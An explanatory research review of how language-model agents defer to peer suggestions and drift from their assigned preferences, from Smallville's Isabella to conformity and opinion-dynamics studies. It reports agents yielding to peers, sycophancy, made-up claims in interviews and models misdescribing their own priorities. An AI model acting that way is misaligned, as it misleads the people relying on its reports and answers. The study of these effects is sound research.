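# How language-model agents' deference to peer suggestions affects their stated preferences

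## The Smallville case and the basic terms

A language model is a program that continues the text it receives. Researchers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop with a role, a memory and some way to act or converse, and they can let many such agents talk to one another. These agents tend to go along with each other's suggestions. Some later describe a suggested interest as their own, so their stated preferences (what they say they like or value when asked) drift from the ones their designers gave them.

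*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) is an early report of this. The researchers ran 25 agents for two simulated days in a small game world called Smallville. They gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, an initial intention to hold a Valentine's Day party there and did not script the rest. Other agents suggested ideas for the party, including a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. She rarely said no, although the researchers judged that these ideas did not fit her interests or character. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!"

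The case concerns a matter of taste, while most experiments on how models yield to others measure wrong answers to factual questions. This makes Isabella's reply unusual but thin evidence. Park and colleagues caution that verbs such as "going" or "deciding" are shorthand when they describe agents. They compare their agents to animated film characters and claim no genuine agency for them.

### Agent, persona, prompt and peer

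Smallville has a cafe, a bar, a park, a school, a dormitory, houses and shops. At each time step, every agent outputs a sentence describing its current action, for example that Isabella is checking her emails, and the game engine turns the sentence into movement on the map. Agents near one another may start a conversation. News of the party spread through these conversations from Isabella, the only agent who knew of it at the start, until twelve agents knew by the end.

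The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes generative agents of this kind as characters driven by a language model that interact with an environment and with one another. All 25 agents ran on the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, so Isabella differs from John Lin, the town's pharmacist, only in the text the model receives.

Part of that text is the persona, the written description of character, interests and history that an agent is to act from. Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph for each resident. John Lin's paragraph states that he loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) describes these short biographies as covering name, age, job, family, interests and a few habits. An assigned preference is a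 liking that the designer writes into the persona.

*MicroVerse* (2026), a study of how agents' self-descriptions drift, points out that research on persona-based dialogue usually treats the persona as fixed. In Smallville, the persona can change. The system splits the paragraph describing an agent into phrases and stores each as one of the agent's first memories, and the designers expected the agent's summary of itself to evolve as it gained more memories. Some change in what Isabella says about herself is therefore part of the design, and only the direction of that change, toward other residents' interests, needs explaining.

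A prompt is the text the model receives each time it has to produce something. When one resident speaks to another, the system assembles a prompt from a summary of the listener's character, the date and time, what the listener is doing, a digest of relevant memories and the conversation so far. The prompt ends with the question of how the listener would respond. Isabella's answer to the Shakespeare proposal is the model's continuation of such a prompt. Her persona and memories affect the answer only if they are included in the prompt.

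The resident who proposed the reading is Isabella's peer. A peer is another agent, or a participant whom the set-up presents as an equal, who is neither the agent's user nor its operator. Smallville has a separate channel for orders. A user can address an agent as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the words as a directive. When a user, speaking as John Lin's inner voice, told John that he would run against Sam Moore in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. The Shakespeare proposal had no such authority. A peer can also be a person, because people can enter the town as visitors and the residents treat them as they treat each other.

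### Instruction tuning as the suspected cause

Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the underlying model's training. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which does not necessarily make it do what a person asks. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model follow requests and respond helpfully. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Park and colleagues cite for the method, describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3.

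A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies to prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model on these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model so that its replies scored higher with the reward model. Contractors preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. The researchers say the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves.

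Such training might make Isabella unable to refuse. A neighbour's suggestion reaches the model as text in a prompt, much as a user's request does, and a model that has learned to oblige whoever is asking may do the same when playing a character who ought to decline. Park and colleagues thought the same influence also showed in Mei Lin, who often greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and closed by telling him that it had been good talking to him as always.

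They offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it. They wrote of a "possible effect" of instruction tuning, which "seemed" to make the agents overly cooperative. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that sycophancy is a direct consequence of instruction tuning. However, it defines sycophancy in terms of a user's approval, and the other residents are not Isabella's users.

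Isabella's readiness to agree may owe as much to the character she was playing as to how OpenAI trained the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues ask her what she is passionate about these days, and her answer mentions making people feel welcome and included and planning events that people can enjoy. A host with that temperament has her own reasons to take up her guests' ideas, and the case offers no way to separate this influence from the effect of training.

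### What the case cannot show

*Generative Agents* states without hedging that the interests of others came to shape Isabella's "own actual interest", and the evidence it prints is a single reply to a question.

The main text reports no earlier answer to that question, so it is unclear whether Isabella would have said she was interested in literature on the first morning, before anyone had mentioned Shakespeare. The question is also leading. When asked the more open question about her passions, she did not mention literature, at least in the paper's summary of her reply.

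In the same study, Park and colleagues carefully checked whether agents formed relationships, but they describe no comparable check on Isabella's taste for literature. They asked every agent about every other agent at the start and end of the simulation, and the share of possible pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. They also searched the agents' memories for the source of each claimed acquaintance and found that 6 of 453 answers were made up.

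*Lyfe Agents* (2023) shows why a baseline matters. In this simulation, eight agents attend a fair for school clubs, and the researchers asked them which club they wanted to join both before and after it. The agents began with fairly strong opinions, and many became less firm as the simulation went on, which is consistent with peer influence. But one agent, Lorenzo, whose goal was to found a club, showed little loyalty to the anime club even at the start. He often named a different club, apparently because of other cultural interests in his backstory. If the researchers had questioned him only after the fair, they might well have attributed his wavering to peer influence, and Isabella's reply could be misread in the same way.

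There is also no comparison run. To attribute her answer to the Shakespeare proposal, one would want to rerun the town with the same personas but without the proposal, then ask her the same question. Park and colleagues did compare versions of their system with parts of the memory switched off, but every version answered using memories from a single run, because new runs would have diverged from one another. Since two runs can differ by chance, one extra run would provide little evidence. Many would be needed, and the two simulated days had already cost thousands of dollars and taken several days to compute.

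Park and colleagues left comparing different underlying models to future work, and *Agentic Large Language Models* lists dependence on the model, along with sensitivity to prompt wording, among the limits of such simulations. It may no longer be possible to repeat the simulation exactly, because Park and colleagues do not specify which release of gpt-3.5-turbo they used, and a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, gives September 2024 as the shutoff date for one candidate, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. Isabella's conduct was observed in a system from 2023, and new experiments are needed to find out whether newer models behave the same way.

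### Accepting, remembering and claiming

Park and colleagues' account has three steps. Isabella accepts the idea of a Shakespeare reading. The idea, or some conclusion drawn from it, stays in her memory and returns to the prompt when she is asked about literature. She then claims literature as an interest of her own. Each step can occur without the others, though they are easy to treat as one because they seem to follow one another in her case.

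Agents often accept suggestions from others. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of urban travel, found that its agents were too accommodating and hardly ever rejected proposals from family members or friends. They were also too responsive to exhibitions and entertainment events, despite their different assigned personalities and preferences. These findings show what agents go along with, but leave open whether the agents would later say they love exhibitions. A person can host a poetry evening for her guests and still dislike poetry. *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) examines this possibility in agents, looking at what they incorporate from others while retaining a preference.

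An agent can remember a suggestion without accepting it. Smallville stores whatever an agent perceives, so the Shakespeare proposal would have entered Isabella's memory even if she had turned it down. Agents also do not always recall what is stored, because recall depends on how the system selects memories for the prompt. Rajiv Patel, a painter, had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy but told his interviewer that he had not been following the election closely. Tom Moreno remembered that he was to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but was unsure whether there was a party. Agents who knew of an invitation did not always act on it. Of the twelve counted as invited, five came, three cited conflicts, and four expressed interest in the party but had made no plan to attend.

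Finally, an agent can make a claim that has no basis in its experience. Isabella told her interviewer that Sam would make an announcement the next day, although she and Sam had not discussed one. Another resident, Yuriko, said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's general knowledge of the eighteenth-century economist rather than from anything in the town. An enthusiastic yes to a question about literature could arise in a similar way, even without a Shakespeare proposal.

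The paper's appendix contains a second possible instance, which the paper does not discuss. Klaus Mueller is a sociology student who is writing about gentrification. When asked "What is your interest?" he named writing, research and his paper. But when the interviewer asked what inspired him most in life, he said he had a real interest in the intersection of local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature, and was fascinated by another resident's art project. Some of these subjects resemble his neighbours' activities, since John Lin keeps the pharmacy and Sam Moore was running for mayor. The paper prints no conversation in which anyone encouraged Klaus to take up these subjects, so there is no record of him accepting them from others. His two answers also differ a good deal, and if the interviewer had asked only the first question, Klaus would have seemed still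 devoted to gentrification.

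## What an agent's stated preference is

The agent Klaus Mueller gave the same interviewer two quite different accounts of his interests, both times using the same model and persona. Saying that such an agent "likes" something may mean any of four things.

An agent's assigned preference is the one written in its persona, and its stated preference is the one it gives in its answers. Its acted-on preference is what its choices and conduct favour, whatever it says. Economists call this a revealed preference, and most of the studies below use that term. The underlying model also has default leanings, which are what it tends to say or choose when the prompt contains no persona or one that doesn't address the matter. Deference to a peer can change what an agent says and does, but it can't change what the designer originally wrote. It also doesn't change the model's default leanings, because conversations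 in Smallville don't retrain the model.

### The soda and the Shakespeare reading

*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to explain what it means by a consistent agent. One agent says that it is thirsty and does not like sweet drinks, and another offers it a can of soda. If the remark reflected something true of the first agent, that agent should decline and ask for water. Taking the soda without some reason would be inconsistent.

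An agent that says it dislikes sweet drinks and then takes a soda has acted against its stated preference. Whether it has also departed from an assigned preference depends on its persona. If the designer wrote that the agent avoids sugar, its statement matched the persona but its action did not. If the persona never mentioned drinks, the model made up the dislike during the conversation, and the agent broke no instruction by ignoring it.

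An agent that said it disliked sweet drinks might accept a soda because its model tends to accept offers. Such a model would take soda or water, whichever it was offered, so its choice would not be evidence of its taste in drinks. One could test this by putting both on a table with nobody offering either. Thirst could also explain the choice, because a thirsty person will drink something they dislike. The agent's stated preference may not have changed, either. If it still said an hour later that it disliked sweet drinks, it deferred only in its behavior. It would resemble Isabella only if it now said that it liked soda.

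Isabella's case lacks the opening remark, and her persona may not have mentioned literature. Park and colleagues judged that the Shakespeare reading did not fit her interests, but a description of a cafe host can leave out Shakespeare without ruling out an interest in him. If her persona left him out, her "yes" added a preference rather than replacing an earlier one.

The difference matters to a designer because an agent that drops an assigned taste has stopped following its persona, while an agent that fills a gap is doing what every agent must when a question goes beyond the persona. Peers may still determine how the agent fills the gap. If the neighbours had proposed a chess evening, Isabella might have claimed an interest in chess.

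### Opposed agents rarely disagree

Mooney and colleagues tested whether agents act on what they say. They chose nine statements, from "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" to claims about taxes and immigration, and created 4,800 agents for each. The agents covered 960 combinations of age group, gender, American region, type of settlement and education, with five versions of each combination. One version had no added view, two had a mild hint for or against the statement (such as "You drink Coca-Cola"), and two had a strong view for or against it.

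The researchers then asked each agent how far it agreed with the statement, from 1 (absolute disagreement) through 3 (unsure) to 5 (absolute agreement). They used this answer as the agent's preference, rather than the view they had written into the prompt. In the prompts as printed, the agents meant to favour the statement "Beaches are better than mountains" are described as liking mountains and despising beaches, so relying on the assigned preference would have got this topic backwards.

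Nine yes/no questions measured openness, by which the researchers meant readiness to change one's mind under social influence. One was whether the agent often second-guesses its choices after hearing someone else's opinion. The openness score was the number of "yes" answers, but a "yes" to two of the questions indicates less openness. Those two were whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing and whether it stands firm on well-researched decisions. A stubborn agent would say yes only to those two and score 2, while an agent that claimed neither to give way nor to hold its ground would score 0.

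Mooney and colleagues paired agents across the different combinations of preference, openness and prompting strength. One agent opened by asking whether the other thought the statement was true, and each then had up to five turns. The researchers prompted them to discuss the topic truthfully and respond to each other's points. A separate language model read at most the last three statements from each agent and scored their agreement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The analysis used the final score of each conversation.

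In the main runs, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the agents' model, agreement fell, but not far, as the gap in preference widened. Pairs with identical preferences averaged about 4.2, judging by the distribution of scores in the paper, while pairs at opposite ends of the scale averaged between 3.5 and 3.7, a drop of roughly 0.6. Fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Mooney and colleagues describe the typical ending for opposed pairs as neutral, although an average of 3.6 is slightly on the side of agreement.

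The researchers estimate that the opposed pairs should have averaged 1.8, half the observed figure. This assumes that opposed agents should disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree. That may be too demanding, since people often soften their disagreements and the study has no human pairs for comparison. The judge also had instructions to give a 3 whenever both agents listed pros and cons and neither took a strong stance, so some neutral scores may come from cautious phrasing. But the judge could still give an outright quarrel a 1, and there were almost no quarrels, even when the prompts pushed the agents towards firm positions.

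Deference to the partner explains only part of these results. Two agents that both strongly rejected a statement already agreed, so neither had to defer, yet they scored 0.62 points lower on agreement than two agents that both strongly endorsed one. Their scores resembled those of pairs in which one agent rated the statement 2 and the other 5. The model seems to have trouble expressing strong dislike even when the partner shares it. An agent that dislikes sweet drinks might accept the soda partly because refusing means voicing a dislike.

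Agents with higher openness scores agreed more overall. But among pairs with opposite preferences, where openness should matter most, only 6 of 28 combinations of openness scores produced more agreement than pairs in which both agents scored 0. Mooney and colleagues consider this another inconsistency, though given the two reversed questions, it may partly reflect a poor measure of stubbornness.

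The researchers repeated the tests on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, agreement fell as the preference gap grew and rose with openness. None disagreed as strongly as it agreed, and none treated shared dislike the same way as shared liking. Larger models may hold their positions better.

This experiment concerns tastes and opinions, so it is closer to Isabella's case than tests with factual questions are. It compares what agents say in a questionnaire with how they behave in a conversation. Mooney and colleagues did not repeat the preference question after the conversation, so an agent that chatted agreeably about Coca-Cola might still have rated it 1 if asked again.

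### Values missing from the start

An agent may also fail to express its assigned preferences from the start. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) separates instantiation, whether an agent expresses its assigned values when first deployed, from retention, whether those values remain recognisable after repeated conversations.

They based about 1,200 personas on real respondents to the World Values Survey, a cross-national survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each respondent's answers to ten questions gave the persona a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values (such as religion and family authority) to secular-rational values (such as science and individual choice). The other runs from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (tolerance, trust and creativity). The agents discussed 15 topics, including water limits for farmers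 and the retirement age, in about 4,000 conversations. Each agent took part in about six conversations, and a summary of each one was added to its memory for the next.

Three models played the personas, and another model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged which values each agent expressed in its first two conversations and over its whole history. The strict criterion required an agent to lean clearly towards its assigned side, while the lenient criterion also accepted a balanced position.

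| Model | Expressed assigned values at the outset: strict (lenient) | Drifted later: strict (lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% (52.5%) | 1.9% (0.8%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% (47.5%) | 3.9% (1.0%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% (37.1%) | 6.4% (2.4%) |

By the strict criterion, more than half of the personas failed at the outset with every model, and roughly 2 to 6% drifted afterwards.

Most of the agents whose final values differed from their personas had already departed from them in the first two conversations. Comparing only the persona with the last conversation would miss this, and would suggest that over half of the GPT-4o agents changed their values while talking to others. It could also look like the agents settled on a common outlook through discussion, because the share with traditional, survival-minded profiles rose from 10.3% as assigned to 18.4% at the end with GPT-4o, and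 to 39.2% with Gemma-4-E4B. But all agents in a run share one underlying model, so its default leanings can pull them in the same direction without any of them persuading another.

The outset in this study consists of two full conversations with peers, averaging nearly ten turns each, so an agent that gave way in its first exchange would count as a failure of instantiation. Two further results suggest that giving way to peers was not the main cause of these failures. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details from 82 personas and left only the values, the strict success rate rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, although the agents were still talking to peers. Gemma-4-E4B improved only to 39%. The odds of straying from assigned values were also about five times as high for GPT-4o agents whose prompts told them to be persuasive, and three times as high for such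 agents on the other models. With Gemma-4-E4B, agents told to be receptive strayed less often, whereas one would expect them to stray more if peers were talking agents out of their values.

The low drift figures deserve more suspicion. The prompt reminded every agent that values are "deeply ingrained" and need time and repeated engagement to change, so some of the stability may be obedience to the prompt. The judge also rated the early conversations in the same pass as the whole history, which included them, and this made a difference between the two ratings less likely to appear. On a sample of 40 conversations, the judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between failure rates above 50% and drift rates below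 7%, but the instruction about ingrained values could have hidden a good deal of drift.

The study concerns broad values rather than tastes, and it does not isolate the effect of any single peer suggestion. It makes the lack of a first interview with Isabella a more serious problem, because even if her persona had listed all her interests, an interviewer could not have assumed that she would report them correctly on the first morning.

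### A lasting preference or a continued role

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent's words report, accurately or not, something it prefers. Researchers disagree about whether agents have stable preferences to report. Some think language models have lasting dispositions that their answers and choices reveal. Others think an answer only continues the role the prompt set up, so a different prompt would produce a different preference.

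*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. It treats the principles a model gives in reply to general questions as its stated preferences, and its pattern of decisions in concrete scenarios as its revealed preferences. The two often diverge in people, partly because people state ideals or say what sounds respectable. According to the summary in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Gu and colleagues found substantial divergence in models too.

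Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that this did not test revealed preferences, because a model told that it controls a runaway trolley faces a hypothetical case and has no reason to think its choice has consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. The models showed recognisable preferences, such as avoiding tedious work. They chose the shorter version of a sorting task more often than the shorter version of a creative one. When choosing which of two questions to answer, more capable models were also less likely to show circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The correlation between capability and circular choices was -0.67.

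Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because several models favoured whichever option was in a particular position. Excluding the models that did this most strongly left the correlation for questions at -0.60, but weakened the correlation for occupational tasks to -0.25, which could easily be chance.

Even a coherent ranking of preferences may have little influence on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. But trying to use these preferences to get better work out of the models had no reliable effect, as Wang and colleagues report.

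A model can also describe its own priorities inaccurately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked, separately, how likely the illness was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the decisions, they inferred how heavily each model weighed missed illnesses against false alarms and deferrals. They also asked the models to state these weights. The stated weights matched between 24% and 58% of the models' decisions, and the inferred weights matched between 61% and 82%, partly because they had been fitted to those same decisions. But the lowest figure for stated weights, from GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, is worse than picking one of the three options at random. A model might report its preferences in drinks more accurately than these professional trade-offs, but the result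 gives little reason to trust an agent's account of itself.

How closely a model's stated preferences match its choices depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. When the models had to pick a side every time, the two resulting rankings of values correlated at only about 0.2 for one large Llama model. When the researchers let that model answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and ranked the values by the remaining answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because the models so rarely took a side.

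Forced choices therefore record some indecision as preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) lists option order, task presentation and persona among the things that can alter a model's choices. However, *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that one such change, naming the values at stake in everyday dilemmas, generally had less effect on the decisions of larger models and models with more alignment training.

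The best evidence about roles comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict how much the model favoured each task. They trained it on the models' default role of helpful assistant, where it scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When a prompt gave one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, an evil persona, the same probe scored harmful tasks higher. Changing Gemma's activity along the direction the probe had found could also make the model choose almost any task, so the probe had detected something that affects choices.

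The personas evidently share some mechanisms for preferring things, but what they prefer depends on the role. Gilg and colleagues looked for an underlying preference that persisted across all the personas and found no clear sign of one. The stable preferences that Wang and colleagues measured in 20 models are consistent with this result because those models had no special personas. Those preferences are default leanings, and a model may return to them whenever it plays its usual role.

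For an agent such as Isabella, the role consists of text, including memories of what her neighbours said. Gilg and colleagues found that adding a line such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt shifted the models' choices between tasks, and the probe's readings followed the shifts closely. A remembered suggestion might have a similar effect, though they did not test one. However, when Mahajan and colleagues gave models their own ranking of the 16 values as an instruction, the models' choices in the dilemmas did not reliably move closer to it, and for many models they moved further away. A single liking, such as an interest in literature, may be easier to follow than a list of sixteen priorities.

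## Deference compared with learning, persuasion and courtesy

Deference means accepting a suggestion or view because a particular party offered it, beyond what its content or its value as evidence supports. Isabella may instead have had a good reason to accept the Shakespeare reading. A neighbour might have told her something new about her guests, or made a case for Shakespeare that appealed to her. She might also have agreed out of politeness, or because people who plan a party together have to use some of each other's ideas.

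The definition depends on why an agent accepts a suggestion, so we cannot tell whether Isabella deferred just by reading the transcript. We would have to change the conversation and see what she does. If she would also have taken up the idea from an unsigned card on the cafe noticeboard, she probably accepted it for its content. The content explains very little if she would have accepted a chess evening just as readily from the same neighbour.

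*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) makes this kind of comparison with users instead of peers. Models endorsed a conflicting answer more often when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they had to evaluate both answers together, so their endorsement depended partly on how the answer was presented, apart from its merits.

Some trust in the speaker is reasonable, though. If John Lin, the town's pharmacist, recommends a cough medicine, his job is a reason to believe him, so an agent that takes his advice has not deferred in this sense. An agent that takes his advice on Shakespeare just as readily probably has deferred, because his job is no reason to believe him on that subject.

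### Informational and normative influence

Social psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s. In Solomon Asch's experiments, a person had to say publicly which of three lines matched another in length, just after a group of peers had given a wrong answer. The number of errors showed how often people yielded but not why, so Asch (1952) interviewed them individually, asking among other things whether they had deliberately abandoned their own judgement.

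Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished informational from normative influence. Informational influence leads someone to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads someone to conform to another's expectations, where meeting them brings good feeling and failing to meet them brings alienation. A person who misjudges the lengths of two lines may change their mind after seeing measurements from a reliable instrument. This influence is informational because the person isn't trying to meet anyone's expectations.

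They tested the distinction on 101 students, using Asch's task with three other participants who unanimously gave wrong answers 24 times. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.1 errors by going along with them, and students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made 5.9. The researchers told another set of students behind partitions that their group was competing for theatre tickets. These students made 12.5 errors, although the tickets were for the groups with the fewest errors. Seven of the 15 students in the competing groups spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the other members, and nobody in the comparison condition did.

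The lines were equally easy to judge in each condition, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed the extra errors to normative influence. Even the students who sat behind partitions and had no prize to win made more errors than people judging alone. The researchers thought these students were treating the others' answers as information, but that inference is less secure because many of the students had not realised that their answers were anonymous.

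The reason someone gave way does not show whether their opinion changed. Deutsch and Gerard point out that people can say things they don't believe in order to match the beliefs of others. Psychologists call this public compliance, and they call a real change of opinion private acceptance. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished three processes of social influence. In compliance, a person goes along to get a favourable reaction. In identification, they adopt a view as part of a relationship with whoever holds it. In internalization, they accept it because it fits their own values. In a later account of the model, Kelman contrasts temporary, superficial changes with lasting ones that become part of a person's beliefs and values.

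According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance. Normative influence can too, if someone goes along with a view at first and later comes to believe it.

These terms need care when applied to agents, because the Smallville study does not show that Isabella wants her neighbours to like her. For an agent, normative influence can only mean that its answer changes with signs of what others expect, such as a named speaker or an audience, while the evidence stays the same. Private acceptance can mean that the agent gives the same answer when the peer is gone.

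In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity differs from the answer it states. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" The agent answered alone, then answered again after scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. As the agent began its second answer, the researchers decoded the model's internal activity into words to see whether it still represented the middle step, Spain, which nobody had mentioned.

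The agent's original middle step often still appeared among the decoded candidates, even when the agent switched to its peers' answer. The researchers scored how much more often that step appeared in the top 100 candidates than an unrelated name did. Three models scored 0.85, 0.22 and 0.24, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.03. When the researchers hid the agent's first answer from it, all four models scored between 0.25 and 0.43. Hiding that answer also made one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, give in to its peers on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Deutsch and Gerard had found a similar effect in people, who made far fewer socially influenced errors when they first wrote down their own judgement.

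An agent can therefore state the majority's answer while the model still represents a middle step towards its own answer. Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, and the model may work out "Spain" whenever it reads the question. The agents that gave in also represented the middle step behind their peers' answer, which was "Italy" in this example. The method has no obvious equivalent for tastes, because a liking for literature has no unstated middle step.

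### When three peers should change an agent's mind

On a factual question, probability theory gives a benchmark for how much peers' answers should count. Suppose an agent choosing between A and B is 80% sure of A, so its odds for A are 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three peers, each right 70% of the time, then say B. Each peer had a 30% chance of saying B if A is correct and a 70% chance if B is correct, so each answer multiplies the odds for A by 0.3/0.7.

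If the peers make their mistakes independently, the new odds are:

4 × (0.3/0.7)³ ≈ 0.31

This corresponds to a probability of about 24% for A, so the agent is right to switch to B. Two such peers would have been enough, since they would have lowered the probability of A to 42%.

Now suppose that the three peers always make the same mistakes. Once one has answered, the other two add nothing, and they count as a single peer:

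4 × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.7

A still has a probability of about 63%, so switching is wrong. Because the agent hears the same three answers in both cases, whether switching is sound learning depends on how the peers' errors are related.

Agents that run on the same model are likely to share many errors, so their agreement may add little to the information an agent already has. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used five GPT-4o agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, and they specify that answering "independently" means only that the agents did not communicate.

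An agent may also switch when it should not because it has misjudged the evidence. It might wrongly believe that its peers are right 95% of the time, or fail to notice that they are copies of one another. The benchmark shows that the agent responded too strongly, but not whether deference or a misjudgment caused the switch. One way to tell is to give the agent the peers' track record and see whether it adjusts.

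### Why the calculation does not carry over to tastes

The calculation works because a peer who is usually right is more likely to say B when B is true. A neighbour's proposal isn't connected in this way to what Isabella already likes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she likes literature, and the neighbour proposes Shakespeare readings to everyone. He would have proposed one to her whether or not she liked literature, so the chance stays at 20%, however many neighbours like him do the same.

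There are exceptions. An old friend who knows her habits might be twice as likely to suggest a reading if she likes literature as if she doesn't. His suggestion would double the odds that she likes it from 0.25 to 0.5, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. A person with very similar tastes can also help her predict what she would enjoy. Someone who has just met her has neither this knowledge of her habits nor these shared tastes.

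One might reply that this treats tastes as facts to be discovered, when people often acquire them from others. If a friend explains what to listen for in a difficult composer, or takes someone to a first concert, the liking that follows is genuine. Peers can supply reasons and experiences as well as evidence, so it would be odd to call every taste acquired with their help deference.

A neighbour could also give an agent like Isabella a reason, by connecting Shakespeare with things already in her persona, such as her pleasure in bringing people together. If that connection is what changes her answer, the process resembles Kelman's internalization.

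Learning from experience is harder to attribute to agents. When Isabella attends a poetry reading in Smallville, the model describes the event without producing any verse for her to hear, and a sentence saying that she enjoyed it may enter her memory. If the model describes almost every social event as enjoyable, that memory is poor evidence that the reading suited her. It would be better evidence if residents with little interest in books came away bored, but Mooney and colleagues' agents had trouble expressing strong dislike.

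### Persuasion in the Ship of Theseus debates

Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (*EPJ Data Science*), argue that agents come to agree with each other through persuasion rather than sycophancy or blind conformity. In their simulated debates over many rounds, populations of agents consistently moved towards agreement. They attribute this to an asymmetric process in which agents more readily accepted views favourable to the statement under discussion. Fallacious arguments also influenced the agents, especially arguments that relied on irrelevant premises or on someone's credibility.

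*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, describes the setup in detail. The 140 agents ran on a small Mistral or Llama model and debated the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after its crew has replaced every part. In some runs the statement under debate was that the ship was still the same, and in others that it was completely different. Each agent had an opinion on the statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion, and another declared that it accepted, rejected or ignored it. Accepting moved the listener's opinion one point towards the speaker's.

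In one set-up, every Mistral agent began by disagreeing with the statement that the ship was the same, and 101 of the 140 disagreed strongly, yet the population ended up agreeing with it. The agents therefore did not simply follow the majority. Persuasion by peers cannot fully explain the result either. Accepting a view moves an agent only towards a view that another agent holds, so acceptance alone could not have taken anyone beyond mild disagreement. Rejections may account for the rest of the shift. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) describes a similar debate rule, in which an agent that rejects a view moves one point away from it.

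The wording of the statement seems to have influenced agents more than the question about the ship did. When starting opinions were evenly spread, agents came to agree with whichever statement they were given, that the ship was the same or that it was different. If arguments about the ship had decided the outcome, agents should have agreed with one statement and disagreed with the other. Llama agents accepted almost any view at high rates in these runs, which is hard to distinguish from indiscriminate agreement. The earlier version named sycophancy as one of the agents' main characteristics, but the published article rejects that interpretation.

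The design, as the earlier version describes it, makes it hard to separate persuasion from deference. Every speaker gave a position and an argument together, so no run shows how listeners respond to a position alone. Listeners changed their opinions after 45% to 77% of fallacious arguments, depending on the model and set-up, but the main text gives no matching rate for sound arguments. Without one, a Llama agent that changes its opinion after a fallacy may simply be accepting whatever it is told.

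The listeners' explanations do little to show whether they were persuaded. The prompt told them to declare their verdict first and then complete the phrase "because", so a model could have accepted the view for any reason and supplied a justification afterwards. The simulation also treated every declared acceptance as a change of opinion and used it as the agent's position in later debates, so its records do not distinguish polite concessions from real changes of opinion.

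The interpretation has nevertheless gained some acceptance. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier work as identifying "selective agreement" as the mechanism at the level of individual agents, but describes the evidence on how agents' opinions evolve as largely qualitative.

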